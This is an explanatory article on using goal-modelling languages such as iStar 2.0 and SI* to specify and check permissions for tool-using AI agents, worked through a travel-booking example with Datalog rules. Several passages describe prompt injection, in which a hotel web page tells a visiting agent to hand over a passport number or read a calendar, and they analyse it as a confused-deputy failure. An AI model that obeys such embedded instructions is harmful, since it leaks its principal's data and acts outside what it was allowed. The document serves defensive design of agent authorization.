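# Goal and dependency modelling languages as permission specifications for agentic AI

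## Goal models, tool-using agents and what a permission must say

A goal model is a diagram or formal text that breaks goals into parts and assigns them to actors, which can be people, organisations or pieces of software. Requirements engineers, who work out what a planned system is for before anyone builds it, have drawn such models since the 1990s. Several of their notations record who relies on whom to get something done, and a few also record who owns a resource and who may use it.

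Tool-using agents are much newer. In these systems, a language model carries out a task by choosing and making calls to software tools, for example to read a mailbox, edit a file or pay an invoice. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose task it is. Other software can stop a call that breaks a rule, but only after someone has decided what the rule is and written it down. People who give work to an agent usually write down what they want done rather than rules. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, use the instruction "Handle my travel" as an example. It does not specify a spending limit, whether a non-refundable fare is acceptable, or who may see the traveller's identity documents.

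The instruction lacks a permission specification, which states what actions an agent may take, on what, for whom and under which conditions. Goal-modelling notations are an obvious candidate for writing one, since researchers designed them to describe how people and systems hand work to each other. It is much less clear whether a notation for understanding an organisation can also restrict what software does.

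### Dana's trip

Suppose Dana has to travel for work and tells an assistant agent to book the trip. The assistant may read her calendar to find the dates. It may pay up to 600 euros for a flight. It hands the hotel booking to a second agent that deals only with hotels. It may give Dana's passport number only to the airline.

A human secretary would understand these instructions and also fill in what Dana left out: that permission to read the calendar doesn't include deleting meetings, that the 600 euros is a limit for all attempts together, and that a hotel asking for the passport number on its web form can get it at check-in instead. With an agent, somebody has to write those things down or trust the model to guess them.

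### The parts of a goal model

*iStar 2.0 Language Guide* (Dalpiaz, Franch and Horkoff, 2016) gives the clearest definitions. Its running example is also about travel, with students organising a trip and claiming the money back from their university. An actor can be a role, such as Student, or an "agent", which in the guide means any concrete actor, whether a named person, a university or a program.

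This clashes with how people now use the word "agent". Yu's *Agent-Oriented Modelling* addressed an earlier form of this clash by separating agents in the world from agents as software. An analyst modelling the world takes autonomy as given, because nobody fully controls what a hospital or a travel agency will do, whereas a programmer has to build autonomy in. Dana's assistant is an agent in both senses, because it is software and Dana can't fully predict its behaviour.

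Each actor has four kinds of element. A goal is a state of affairs, such as "flight booked", with a clear test of whether the actor has reached it. A quality is an attribute that the actor wants to some degree, such as low trip cost, and the degree can stay vague. A task is an action that the actor wants someone to carry out. A resource is a physical thing or a piece of information that a task needs, such as Dana's calendar or passport number.

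Refinement splits a goal or a task into parts. In an AND-refinement, all the parts are necessary. For example, "trip booked" needs the dates, the flight and the hotel. In an OR-refinement, any one part is enough, though more than one may happen. The assistant could reach "flight booked" through the airline's own website or through an online travel agency. Permission to reach a goal doesn't cover every way of reaching it, which matters here because the agency route would probably disclose the passport number to someone other than the airline.

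Zhou and Zhang (2026) formalize the same point in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. Let $\Pi_q(g)$ be the plans that achieve goal $g$ with at least quality $q$, let $A(\pi)$ be the permissions that plan $\pi$ requires, and let $G$ be the permissions the agent currently has. The agent should look for a plan $\pi$ in $\Pi_q(g)$ such that $A(\pi) \subseteq G$, and should ask for more authority only if it finds none. The branches under an OR-refinement are a small, hand-drawn version of $\Pi_q(g)$, which is one reason to think goal models could help specify agents' permissions.

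In a dependency, one actor (the depender) relies on another (the dependee) for a goal, quality, task or resource (the dependum). iStar 2.0 gives a dependency these three arguments and two optional ones, an element on the depender's side that explains why it needs the dependum and an element on the dependee's side that explains how it will provide it. For example, Dana depends on the assistant for "flight booked". The assistant depends on the hotel agent for "hotel booked" and on Dana for her calendar.

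The kind of dependum determines how much freedom the dependee has. If it is a goal or a quality, the dependee chooses the method. If it is a task, the depender prescribes the method, although Yu adds that the task description constrains the dependee without spelling out every step. If it is a resource, the dependee just makes it available. The notation can therefore distinguish "get me a flight" from "buy this ticket on this website", as Dana's permissions need to do.

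But a resource dependency on the calendar specifies only that Dana should make the calendar available to the assistant, not what the assistant is permitted to do with it. The "needed by" link, which ties a resource to a task, explicitly leaves open whether the task reads the resource, changes it or uses it up. An iStar 2.0 diagram of the trip could therefore include every actor and resource correctly and still not show whether the assistant may cancel Dana's Thursday meeting.

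A dependency is not a guarantee either. Yu describes dependencies as hints about how an actor will behave, and warns that they leave the depender exposed if the dependee fails. Yu suggests asking whether the dependee needs something in return, whether other ties support the arrangement, and whether a substitute exists. These questions work well for a supplier, but the one about reciprocity works badly for a software agent, which has little to lose by failing Dana. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a pre-draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, doubt that the threat of punishment would deter an agent at all.

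### A family of languages

The original notation, i* (pronounced "i star"), dates from the mid-1990s. It acquired so many extensions and dialects that newcomers struggled to learn it, and in 2016 its research community agreed on a standard core, iStar 2.0. The Goal-oriented Requirements Language (GRL) is closely related but emphasizes non-functional requirements, such as how fast or secure a system should be.

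Tropos is a development method that uses i* concepts throughout. *When security meets software engineering* (Mouratidis, Giorgini and Manson, 2005) describes four phases: a study of the existing organisation, a model of the planned system within it, an architecture, and a detailed design.

KAOS starts more from goals for the whole system than from the interests of individual actors. An analyst breaks each global goal into smaller ones until a single agent can take responsibility for each. A goal assigned to the new software becomes a requirement, and one assigned to a person or an outside system becomes an assumption. Analysts can also write KAOS goals in temporal logic, which has operators for notions such as "always" and "eventually".

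Two further languages from the University of Trento deal directly with permissions. SI* extends i* with ownership, permission, delegation and trust. Its makers had tried to model an electronic payment scheme from Visa and MasterCard and found that i* could not separate offering a service from owning it. SI* therefore distinguishes delegation of execution, which transfers the duty to get something done, from delegation of permission, which transfers the right to do it but not the duty. The later STS-ml expresses security requirements as contracts between actors. Paja, Dalpiaz and Giorgini gave it a formal semantics, so that software can search a model for security requirements that conflict with each other or with an actor's business policies.

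Two different languages have been called "Secure Tropos". *Modeling Security Requirements Through Ownership, Permission and Delegation* (Giorgini, Massacci and colleagues, 2005) uses the name for the Trento language, which later papers call SI*. The subtitle of *Security Requirements Engineering* (Massacci, Mylopoulos and Zannone, 2010) uses both names, SI* for the language and Secure Tropos for the method around it.

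Mouratidis's Secure Tropos is a different language, built around the security constraint, a restriction concerning privacy, integrity or availability that narrows the choice of designs. In one of the 2005 examples, a doctor depends on a patient for health information, and the patient attaches the constraint that the doctor may share it only with consent. The dependency is valid only if both accept the constraint. OMiLAB's *Secure Tropos* page lists this line of work under the University of Brighton, with one version from 2003 to 2013 and another since. Paolo Giorgini co-wrote 2005 papers on both languages, which makes them easier to confuse. The difference matters here because a permission in SI* is a formal relation between actors, while a security constraint in the early Mouratidis diagrams is a short sentence written inside a cloud shape.

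### How a tool-using agent acts

Host software gives the language model a list of tools with descriptions. The model produces a structured call containing a tool's name and arguments. The host runs the call and adds the result to the model's context, which the model uses to choose the next call. Dana's assistant might read the calendar, search for flights on the free dates, find one at 540 euros, fill in the passenger form and pay, without Dana or any programmer having laid out that sequence beforehand.

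Zhu and Cai insist on separating the model from the harness, the surrounding software that holds the memory, tool list, credentials and any approval steps. An agent's power to act depends on the harness and the services it connects to, so a weak model with broad credentials can do more than a strong model with none. Permission is separate from this power, and inspecting the tool list does not show what the agent is permitted to do.

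The loop also has a weakness, because results come back as text, which can contain instructions. A hotel's web page might tell any visiting agent to submit the guest's passport number. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat this attack, known as prompt injection, as a failure of authorization, since the agent had permission to read the page but not to follow instructions in it. They assume that language models can't reliably judge what they are permitted to do. A model's choice of tool is therefore a proposal that something outside the model has to approve or reject.

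That leaves three jobs, which are easy to confuse. First, someone decides on a permission, as when Dana, or her employer through its travel policy, settles on 600 euros. Second, someone writes the permission in a form that people can review and software can check. Third, an enforcement point, the software that allows or blocks an action when the agent attempts it, applies the written permission. Bucci and colleagues likewise want to keep the prompt, the policy and the execution separate because, they argue, agents interpret restrictions in a prompt rather loosely.

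A permission's limits can be kept in one of these jobs and lost in the next. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send a certain summary to Alice. The written policy records the content and the recipient correctly, but the system then issues a credential that grants a general right to send mail. The mail service can verify that credential and still deliver the summary to Bob. Dana's ceiling could be lost in the same way if the assistant ends up holding a card number with no limit attached.

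Zhou and Zhang state the requirement as an inclusion. Let $P$ be the approved policy, $M(P)$ the credentials and checks that implement it, and $E(M(P))$ all the effects those controls would let through. A mapping $\alpha$ restates the effects in the vocabulary of the policy. Then

$$\alpha(E(M(P))) \subseteq \mathrm{Allowed}(P).$$

Controls violate the condition if they allow even one effect outside the policy. They can block more than the policy requires and still satisfy the condition, but they then prevent some useful work. A program can check the condition if, among other things, the policy and the tools' effects are both written in a suitably restricted language and no action can bypass the checks. Datalog, a logic of facts and if-then rules, is one such language, and Giorgini and colleagues used it for the tool that reasons about SI* models. Sharing a logic doesn't give goal models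 and policies the same vocabulary, but it makes translating a goal model into a machine-checkable policy look easier than it does from the diagrams.

The inclusion protects only the step from writing to enforcing. If Dana meant 600 euros including luggage but the written policy excludes luggage from the 600 euros, even perfect enforcement will apply the wrong rule. Zhu and Cai want to turn natural-language intent into a policy that people can review, and they list detecting ambiguity in that process as an open research problem. Goal models are meant to turn vague wishes into agreed written requirements, so if they can help, it is probably with deciding and writing.

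### What a permission specification must state

Several groups have listed what authorization for agents requires. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 primary sources and arrived at seven requirements, which they don't claim are minimal or complete. Ibrahim and Li propose six in *Overlaying Governance* (2026). Zhu and Cai name the fields a permission should contain, and Bucci and colleagues borrow seven aspects of everyday sharing from Marc Stiegler. All of these are proposals, argued mostly from known kinds of failure. They overlap heavily, and merging them gives ten points.

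1. Who acts for whom. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) sets out three things that a third party, here the airline, should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has the permissions it needs. Lending the assistant Dana's password defeats this. Bucci and colleagues call that impersonation, because Dana could not then shut out the agent without shutting out herself, and no log could tell the two apart.

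2. Action and object. "Read Dana's calendar" names both; "calendar access" names only one. If the calendar tool also offers a delete function, that shows what the assistant can do and is no evidence of what it may do.

3. Limits on values. The 600 euros need a scope as well as an amount. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that passes the job to two others, each with a limit of one. Both stay within their limits and together they buy two. A retry after a timeout can have the same result, if the first purchase had in fact gone through. A specification has to make clear that the limit covers all agents and all attempts, and checking it takes a record of earlier purchases.

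4. Purpose. The assistant may read the calendar in order to find travel dates, and not to work out whom Dana has been meeting. Ibrahim and Li model delegation on a contract, which settles constraints and purposes as well as parties. Common access tokens are much cruder. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a token scope such as "email.send" carries no information about the task or the recipient.

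5. Duration. A permission can end at a set time or with the task, and the two often come apart: a token may still be valid a week after the assistant has booked the trip. Other conditions of validity belong here too. Ibrahim and Li give the example of an employee who lets an agent read her mailbox only from inside the company network.

6. Revocation. Dana should be able to withdraw the hotel agent's authority without stopping the assistant. The specification also has to deal with work already under way. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking a permission blocks later reads and retries, but does not by itself cancel a request that a service is already processing, and it cannot recall information from someone who has received it. If the passport number has gone to the wrong company, revocation comes too late.

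7. Further delegation. The usual rule is attenuation: each further delegation may narrow authority but never widen it. The hotel agent gets the dates and a hotel budget, and gets neither the passport number nor the flight money. Whether to forbid re-delegation outright is a matter of dispute. Zhu and Cai want each permission to state whether its holder may pass it on, and want a way to mark some decisions as non-delegable. Bucci and colleagues consider bans on re-delegation counterproductive, because a holder who can't delegate will share a password or relay requests, and the audit trail then loses track of who did what.

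8. Human approval. The specification should state which actions wait for a person's consent, who that person is, and what the consent covers. Dana might want to see any non-refundable fare before the assistant pays. More approvals are not always safer. Someone who gets a request every few minutes starts clicking OK without reading, and Zhu and Cai observe that a user who approves a general plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later call.

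9. Memory and data flow. The passport rule concerns where information goes after the assistant has properly obtained it, so a check on access alone will not enforce it. Two harmless permissions can also combine badly, as when an agent may read a private file and may send email. Surapani and colleagues extend the worry to inference, since calendar, location and contacts together can reveal what none of them reveals separately, and they found no mechanism that limits the combined use of information to what the task needs. Memory stretches the problem over time. An assistant that keeps the passport number for the next trip has retained data, and whether it may use that data again is a further question that the specification has to answer.

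10. Accountability. There must be a record of who gave which permission to whom, and when, so that an investigator can trace a payment back through the agents to a person. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The record has to end with a human being or an organisation, because, as Bucci and colleagues put it, an agent that exists for a few seconds can never be the responsible party.

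## Ownership, permission and delegation in the SI* language

SI* comes closest to what Dana needs because it separates delegation of execution from delegation of permission and has rules for deriving who ends up with each. Its designers made this separation by splitting up the i* dependency.

### Why a dependency is not a permission

Suppose an i* diagram shows the assistant depending on the hotel agent for "hotel booked". The arrow combines two claims: the assistant has handed over the job, and it believes that the hotel agent will do it. Giorgini, Massacci and colleagues (2005), in *Modeling Social and Individual Trust in Requirements Engineering Methodologies*, wrote this as an equivalence. For a goal or task $S$,

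$$\mathrm{depends}(A,B,S) \iff \mathrm{del\_exec}(A,B,S) \wedge \mathrm{trust\_exec}(A,B,S),$$

where the first term on the right is delegation of execution and the second is $A$'s belief that $B$ can deliver. Neither term gives $B$ a right to do anything. The hotel agent could have the job and the assistant's full confidence, and still have no permission to spend a cent.

Resources work differently. Leaving out an identifier for the certificate, the equivalence for a resource $R$ is

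$$\mathrm{depends}(A,B,R) \iff \mathrm{del\_perm}(B,A,R) \wedge \mathrm{trust\_perm}(B,A,R).$$

Permission runs in the opposite direction from dependency. If the assistant depends on Dana for her calendar, Dana permits the assistant to use it and trusts the assistant to use it correctly. On this reading, i* contains a permission, but only for resources and only together with trust. Dana cannot draw a grant to an agent she doesn't trust, which is a serious gap when the agent belongs to a company she has never heard of.

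### At least and at most

Giorgini and colleagues made the refinement in their July 2005 report, after learning from a compliance study that their earlier concepts were too coarse. Their example has three people. Bob is a student and owns his academic record. Sam manages the student IT system, which stores the record. Alice, an administrator, wants data on student performance.

Alice delegates execution to Sam. She wants him to deliver *at least* the data she asked for, and isn't interested in whether Bob trusts him. Bob delegates permission to Sam. He wants Sam to provide *at most* the relevant information, without revealing who Bob is, and has no stake in Alice's statistics. Sam now has a duty from one person and a right from another, concerning the same service. ("Service" is the report's collective word for goals, tasks and resources.)

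In their 2007 chapter *An Ontology for Secure Socio-Technical Systems*, Massacci, Mylopoulos and Zannone compare delegation of execution to calling an external procedure, and delegation of permission to issuing a digital credential or a signed letter. The comparison applies easily to tool-using agents. The message that gives a sub-agent its task delegates execution, and the access token delegates permission. Developers often send both together, which makes it easy to forget that they are separate decisions.

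SI* divides trust in the same way. Trust of execution is the belief that someone will at least do what was delegated to them, and trust of permission is the belief that they won't go beyond what they were permitted to do. Dana may think the hotel agent is excellent at finding rooms but have no idea what it does with her card.

The two kinds of trust also pass through a refinement in opposite directions. Trust of execution passes from the whole to its parts, so if Dana trusts the assistant to get the whole trip booked, she trusts it to get each part done. Trust of permission passes from a part to the whole, because an actor that never goes beyond the actions needed for booking a hotel never goes beyond the larger set needed for the trip. The reverse doesn't follow, since an assistant that sticks to trip-related actions could still do more to the calendar than read it.

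Three further relations connect an actor to a service. An actor *requests* a service if it wants the service fulfilled, *provides* it if it can fulfil it, and *owns* it if it has full authority over access and use. The services an AI agent provides correspond roughly to its tool list. Bob owns his record although Sam's servers provide it, so Sam needs Bob's consent.

Organisations regularly give permissions to outsiders they have no particular reason to trust, such as cleaning firms and network suppliers. Giorgini and colleagues consider this secure if someone monitors the outsider. If Bob doesn't trust Sam with his privacy, he can rely on an ombudsman to check whether Sam exceeds his permission. Alice can likewise ask her secretary to check that Sam keeps entering new data. Formally, a monitored actor counts as trusted if the delegator trusts the monitor.

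Trust can also come from a role. In a bank example from the April 2005 paper on social and individual trust, the branch manager role trusts the chief accountant role to approve payment orders, and rules pass this trust down to the individuals who hold those posts. But one manager has had trouble with one accountant and distrusts her. The solver detects the contradiction and may add monitoring of the accountant by someone the manager trusts to do it. The same conflict would arise if an employer approved a hotel agent for all staff but one employee had seen it misbehave.

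### The rules

An analyst draws the model in a program called ST-Tool, which translates the diagram into Datalog facts. A fixed set of rules then derives everything that follows from the facts, and a solver called DLV tests the result. In the rules below, the arrow means "holds if" and ∧ means "and". Capitalized words such as "Giver" and "Taker" stand for any actor, and S, S1 and S2 for any service. The rules that Giorgini and colleagues give for permission begin with chains:

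```
P1  delegateChain(perm, Giver, Taker, S) ← delegate(perm, Giver, Taker, S)
P2  delegateChain(perm, Giver, Last, S)  ← delegate(perm, Giver, Next, S)

∧ delegateChain(perm, Next, Last, S)
P7  has_per(Actor, S)  ← owns(Actor, S)
P8  has_per(Taker, S)  ← delegateChain(perm, Giver, Taker, S)
                         ∧ has_per(Giver, S)
P9  has_per(Actor, S1) ← subgoal(S1, S) ∧ has_per(Actor, S)
```

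P1 and P2 define a chain as one delegation or several in a row. P7 derives permission from ownership, and P8 passes permission along a chain, but only from an actor that has it. This improved on the 2004 rules, which gave permission to anyone who received a delegation and needed a separate check to catch delegators who lacked it themselves. P8 also prevents circular grants from creating permission. If two agents grant each other access to Dana's calendar and neither got it from her, Datalog derives no permission for either, because it works forward from the facts and no chain begins with an owner.

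The 2005 report is inconsistent about which argument of "subgoal" is the part, so it is unclear whether P9 passes permission down from a goal to its parts or up from the parts to the goal. The rule for trust of execution, which the text describes as flowing top-down, puts the whole first, but the rule that an actor can achieve a goal through one of its alternatives puts the part first. If the whole comes first, P9 would pass permission up, and an agent with permission to book the hotel would also have permission for the entire trip.

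The 2007 chapter mostly settles the matter, though not as cleanly as one would like. Its version of the rule has a misprint, with the permission in the condition belonging to a different actor from the one in the conclusion. The accompanying text has entitlements spreading "through service refinement", and uses almost the same words for objectives, which have to go from a goal to its parts. Where something travels the other way, as the owner's worries do, the chapter says "upwards". The natural reading is that permission for a whole gives permission for its parts:

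$$\mathrm{has\_per}(\mathit{Actor},\mathit{part}) \leftarrow \mathrm{subgoal}(\mathit{whole},\mathit{part}) \wedge \mathrm{has\_per}(\mathit{Actor},\mathit{whole}).$$

On that reading, permission for a goal covers the alternatives of an OR-refinement as well as the necessary parts of an AND-refinement, because both count as subgoals. If Dana gives the assistant permission for "flight booked", it therefore has permission for every route in the diagram, including the online travel agency that would see her passport number. To exclude that route, she has to grant permission for the airline route alone and not for the parent goal.

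Delegation of execution has its own chain rules, E1 and E2, which are P1 and P2 with "exec" in place of "perm". Duty and permission then meet:

```
E7   should_do(Taker, S)   ← delegateChain(exec, Giver, Taker, S)
                             ∧ provides(Taker, S)
E8   should_do(Actor, S)   ← requests(Actor, S) ∧ provides(Actor, S)
Ax1  can_execute(Actor, S) ← should_do(Actor, S) ∧ has_per(Actor, S)
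Ax2  can_execute(Giver, S) ← delegateChain(exec, Giver, Taker, S)
                             ∧ can_execute(Taker, S)
Ax3  can_execute(Actor, S) ← OR_subgoal(S1, S) ∧ can_execute(Actor, S1)
Ax4  can_execute(Actor, S) ← AND_decomp(S, S1, S2)
                             ∧ can_execute(Actor, S1)
                             ∧ can_execute(Actor, S2)
```

An actor should perform a service if it is able to and either wants the result or another actor has delegated it the service. An actor "can execute" a service if it can get the service fulfilled. This holds if the actor has both the duty and the permission to perform the service (Ax1), delegates it to an actor who can execute it (Ax2), can execute one of its alternatives (Ax3), or can execute both parts of its AND-refinement (Ax4).

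Dana also has interests as an owner, which is a different matter from whether the trip gets booked. The rules express her confidence as the absence of a reason to worry, and call the worried state "diffident". In P13 the part comes first:

```
P10  confident(owner, Actor, S) ← owns(Actor, S) ∧ not diffident(Actor, S)
P11  diffident(Giver, S) ← delegateChain(perm, Giver, Taker, S)
                           ∧ diffident(Taker, S)
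P12  diffident(Giver, S) ← delegateChain(perm, Giver, Taker, S)
                           ∧ not trustChain(perm, Giver, Taker, S)
P13  diffident(Actor, S) ← subgoal(S1, S) ∧ diffident(Actor, S1)
```

One untrusted recipient anywhere down the chain is enough to make the owner diffident. Worry about a part spreads to the whole.

The last group concerns need-to-know, or as the report prefers, need-to-have:

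```
Ax9   need_to_have_perm(Actor, S) ← should_do(Actor, S)
Ax10  need_to_have_perm(Giver, S) ← delegate(perm, Giver, Taker, S)
                                    ∧ not other_delegater(Giver, Taker, S)
                                    ∧ need_to_have_perm(Taker, S)
Ax11  other_delegater(Giver, Taker, S) ← delegate(perm, Rival, Taker, S)

∧ need_to_have_perm(Rival, S)

∧ Giver ≠ Rival
```

An actor needs a permission if it has to do the job itself, or if it is the link through which the permission reaches someone who does. Ax10 and Ax11 are complicated because they handle cases where a permission reaches an actor by more than one route. In the report's example, Bob has given both Alice and Carol permission to use his data, and both have passed it to the faculty secretariat. The secretariat needs only one of them as a source, so DLV finds two solutions, one in which Alice needs the permission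 and one in which Carol does. Massacci and colleagues note that this makes the search harder.

### Dana's trip as facts

The trip has three jobs: find the dates in the calendar, buy the flight from the airline and book the hotel. The predicate for AND-refinement takes only two parts, so the flight and hotel need an intermediate goal, "bookings". The analyst's first attempt might be:

```
requests(dana, trip)
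AND_decomp(trip, dates, bookings)
AND_decomp(bookings, flight, hotel)

owns(dana, dates)    owns(dana, flight)    owns(dana, hotel)

provides(assistant, dates)
provides(assistant, flight)
provides(hotelAgent, hotel)

delegate(exec, dana, assistant, dates)
delegate(exec, dana, assistant, flight)
delegate(exec, dana, assistant, hotel)
delegate(exec, assistant, hotelAgent, hotel)

delegate(perm, dana, assistant, dates)
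delegate(perm, dana, assistant, flight)
```

In this example, Dana also trusts the assistant in both senses for all three jobs. The assistant trusts the hotel agent to deliver a room but not to stay within its permission.

Dana gave one instruction, but she delegates execution three times because E1 and E2 apply to a single service and don't carry a duty through a refinement. If the analyst had written only that Dana delegates "trip", the assistant would have had no duty to find the dates or buy the flight, and the derivation would have stopped there. The 2007 rules fix this by passing an actor's aims to the parts of a goal. Dana owns the individual jobs for a related reason. Need-to-have doesn't pass through a refinement in either version, so if she owned "trip" as a whole, she would have a permission that no actor was counted as needing.

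E7 gives the assistant the duty to find the dates and buy the flight, and it has permission for both through P7 and P8. The assistant can therefore execute both by Ax1, and so can Dana by Ax2. For the hotel, E2 builds a chain of execution from Dana through the assistant to the hotel agent, and E7 gives the hotel agent the duty, but no chain of permission leads to it. Ax1 therefore fails for the hotel, and Ax4 fails for the bookings and then for the trip.

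The 2005 report lists eleven properties that a good design should have. One of them, Pro8, is that whoever requests a service must be able to execute it. Dana requests the trip but can't execute it, so the design violates Pro8. The design does satisfy Pro2, a weaker property that doesn't involve permission, because every job ends up with someone able to do it, and an i* diagram of the design would look complete.

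**The untrusted recipient.** The obvious repair is to extend the permission along the same route as the duty:

```
delegate(perm, dana, assistant, hotel)
delegate(perm, assistant, hotelAgent, hotel)
```

The hotel agent now has permission through the assistant (P8), Ax1 holds for the hotel, and Pro8 holds for the trip. But Pro5 requires every chain of permission to have a matching chain of trust, and the chains from the assistant to the hotel agent and from Dana to the hotel agent have none. Dana is also diffident about the hotel (P12), so the design violates Pro6, which requires owners to be confident.

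The analyst could clear the error by adding the fact that the assistant trusts the hotel agent, without anyone having learned anything new about that agent. Trust is transitive under these rules, so Dana would then count as trusting the hotel agent too, although she may not know it exists. DLV cannot distinguish a well-founded trust fact from one added only to clear an error.

**The monitor.** A better repair is to put something in the hotel agent's way. Suppose that all its calls go through a gateway run by Dana's employer:

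```
monitoring(perm, gateway, hotelAgent, hotel)
trust(mon, assistant, gateway, hotel)
```

Two rules do the work:

```
P5  trustChain(perm, Giver, Taker, S)  ← trustChain(mon, Giver, Monitor, S)

∧ monitoring(perm, Monitor, Taker, S)
M6  trustChain(mon, Giver, Monitor, S) ← trustChain(perm, Giver, Next, S)

∧ trustChain(mon, Next, Monitor, S)
```

The assistant counts as trusting the hotel agent under P5 because it trusts the gateway to monitor that agent. Dana trusts the assistant, so under M6 she also trusts its choice of monitor, and P5 then gives her the trust chain she was missing. Pro5 and Pro6 both hold.

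Dana's own trust in the gateway would not have been enough. It would clear the chain from her to the hotel agent but not the one from the assistant, because no rule passes a principal's trust down to the actor working for her. Requiring the intermediary to trust the gateway too makes sense when the intermediary is a clerk who may be blamed for choosing a bad contractor. A software assistant faces no such blame, and "the assistant trusts the gateway" can only mean that whoever configured the assistant accepted the gateway.

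Whether monitoring should count as trust depends on what the monitor can do. The July 2005 report justifies it on the grounds that someone can hold the delegate accountable for wrongdoing. This works for employees and contractors, but Bucci and colleagues' doubts about deterring software agents fully apply here. The April 2005 paper uses a stronger notion of monitoring, which includes controlling execution and correcting unauthorized access. A gateway that blocks a bad payment fits that description and a log that someone reads days later does not, but the model would represent both as the same fact.

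Giorgini and colleagues point out that a monitor often needs access to what it monitors, so the gateway may see Dana's data and need its own permission. If the hotel agent delegates part of its job to a subcontractor, along with permission for it, rule M7 automatically extends the monitoring to the subcontractor. In a real system, someone has to implement this by routing the subcontractor's calls through the gateway as well.

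**The surplus grant.** Now suppose the developer finds it convenient to let the hotel agent look up the dates for itself, and extends the gateway's monitoring to match:

```
delegate(perm, assistant, hotelAgent, dates)
monitoring(perm, gateway, hotelAgent, dates)
trust(mon, assistant, gateway, dates)
```

Pro5, Pro6 and Pro8 still hold, even though the hotel agent can read Dana's calendar and needed only two dates. The agent has a permission it doesn't need: Ax9 doesn't apply because the agent has no duty to find the dates, and Ax10 doesn't apply because it doesn't pass the permission to anyone.

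The 2005 version of the need-to-have property, Pro10, does not detect this. It tests only the owner, and it holds because Dana's permission has reached the assistant, which needs it. The version in the 2007 chapter forbids any actor to have a permission it doesn't need, so the hotel agent violates it. That chapter leaves out monitoring, however, so checking all four stages of this example requires the 2005 rules together with the 2007 property. Once the analyst removes the extra grant, every property holds.

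Under the stricter property, a permission counts as necessary if the duties in the model require it. If the assistant had also asked the hotel agent to work out the dates, and the hotel agent had a tool for it, the calendar permission would have counted as necessary. Delegating more work to an agent can therefore justify giving it more permissions. The property would also reject a deliberate backup route, as in the case of Alice and Carol, because whichever of them DLV picks as the source, the other has a permission that isn't needed.

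### Where the rules let too much through

Two weaknesses follow from the rules themselves, and both matter more for tool-using agents than for the offices the rules were written for.

Permission passes from the whole down to its parts, while trust of permission passes from a part up to the whole, so the untrusted-delegate check can miss an excessive grant. In a variant of the example, Dana owns "trip" as a whole, trusts the hotel agent to keep to hotel bookings, and carelessly grants it permission for the whole trip. By P9, the agent now has permission for the flight and the calendar too. Pro5 requires Dana to trust the agent for the trip, and she does, because her trust for hotel bookings passes up to the whole, so the check finds nothing wrong. This inference is reasonable if the agent never does anything except book hotels, since its extra permission then hardly matters, but an agent that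 reads instructions on web pages is a poor candidate for that assumption. The 2007 need-to-have property does catch the mistake, which is a good reason to check it every time.

The other weakness is that Ax1 deliberately lets the duty and the permission come from different people. Alice gets her statistics because she gave Sam the job and Bob gave him permission to do it. But if an attacker uses a hotel page to tell Dana's assistant to read her calendar, that instruction, written as a fact, is a delegation of execution from the attacker to the assistant. The assistant has the tool, so by E7 it should do the job, and it has Dana's permission, so by Ax1 it can. By Ax2 the attacker can then have the service fulfilled without permission from anyone.

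Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, and prompt injection is a current form of it. The properties about Dana's permissions all hold. Only Pro1, which would require the attacker to trust the assistant to deliver, might fail. SI* helps with injected requests for something Dana never granted, because an attacker's instruction can't create a permission, but it doesn't protect against requests for something the assistant is already permitted to do.

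An earlier version of the language offered a partial remedy. Giorgini, Massacci and colleagues (2004), in *Filling the gap between Requirements Engineering and Public Key/Trust Management Infrastructures*, gave each permission a second service as its purpose, so that a patient could let a clinician use a medical record to provide treatment. Dana could have granted permission to use the calendar only for finding travel dates. The 2005 predicates omit the purpose. Their four arguments are the type of delegation, the two actors and the service.

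The limit on the length of a delegation chain is also gone. In the 2004 rules, each delegation had a depth: 1 meant that the recipient could not pass it on, 2 allowed one further step, and an asterisk allowed any number. A property required the depth to fall with every step. The rules also had separate relations for the right to use a service and the right to grant it to others. Under P8, any actor with a permission can pass it on whole, and so can each recipient. An actor can't give away a service it has no permission for, which is the minimum that attenuation requires, but it never has to give less than it has. The four places also leave no room for an amount or an expiry date that could be reduced at each step.

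The 2005 report justifies dropping depth by citing several case studies, which suggested that depth mattered less than qualifications such as "only to members of the same office". Dana, too, probably cares less about whether two or three agents handle her booking than about which companies run them. The new predicates don't include such qualifications either, though an analyst can write one by hand as a Datalog condition on a grant.

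In SI* as described so far, "calendar" is a single service, and permission for it doesn't distinguish reading from deleting unless the analyst draws them as separate tasks. A later extension by Asnar and colleagues, summarized in *Privacy-Aware Trust Negotiation* by Rios, Fernandez-Gago and Lopez, divides permissions on resources into three types: access, modify and manage. Dana could let the assistant access her calendar but not modify it, which would keep her Thursday meeting safe, at least in the model. Further work by Paci and colleagues lets an actor trust another for one type of permission but not the others.

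### What a passed check proves

In *Requirements Engineering meets Trust Management*, Giorgini, Massacci and colleagues (2004) describe DLV's simplest consistency check as establishing whether any valid scenario satisfies all the constraints. Their own test shows that even this check can be useful. They modelled two patients, three clinicians and a health authority, and required that only a patient's own clinicians could have the patient's data. The patients trusted the authority, the authority trusted the hospital, the hospital trusted its information system, and the system trusted clinicians. Each link looked sensible, but together they authorized every clinician to see every patient's record, so DLV reported an inconsistency. They fixed this by having the information system trust a clinician only for that clinician's own patients.

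A person could have found that by hand in a model with eight actors. It would be much harder with dozens of agents passing grants to each other, and I*-style diagrams become unreadable well before that number. This difficulty is the best argument for having the formal rules.

The properties are checks rather than rules because the system an analyst has modelled may really lack them, and a missing link may be a bug, as Giorgini, Massacci and Zannone explain in *Security and Trust Requirements Engineering*. If Pro8 were a rule, the solver would add the hotel agent's missing permission without anyone having to decide whether the agent should have it.

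Datalog uses negation as failure, meaning that a statement counts as false if it doesn't follow from the facts and rules. For permissions this amounts to default denial, which is how a permission specification ought to behave. The model contains no grant for deleting calendar entries, so the assistant has no permission to delete them, and Dana didn't have to think of forbidding it.

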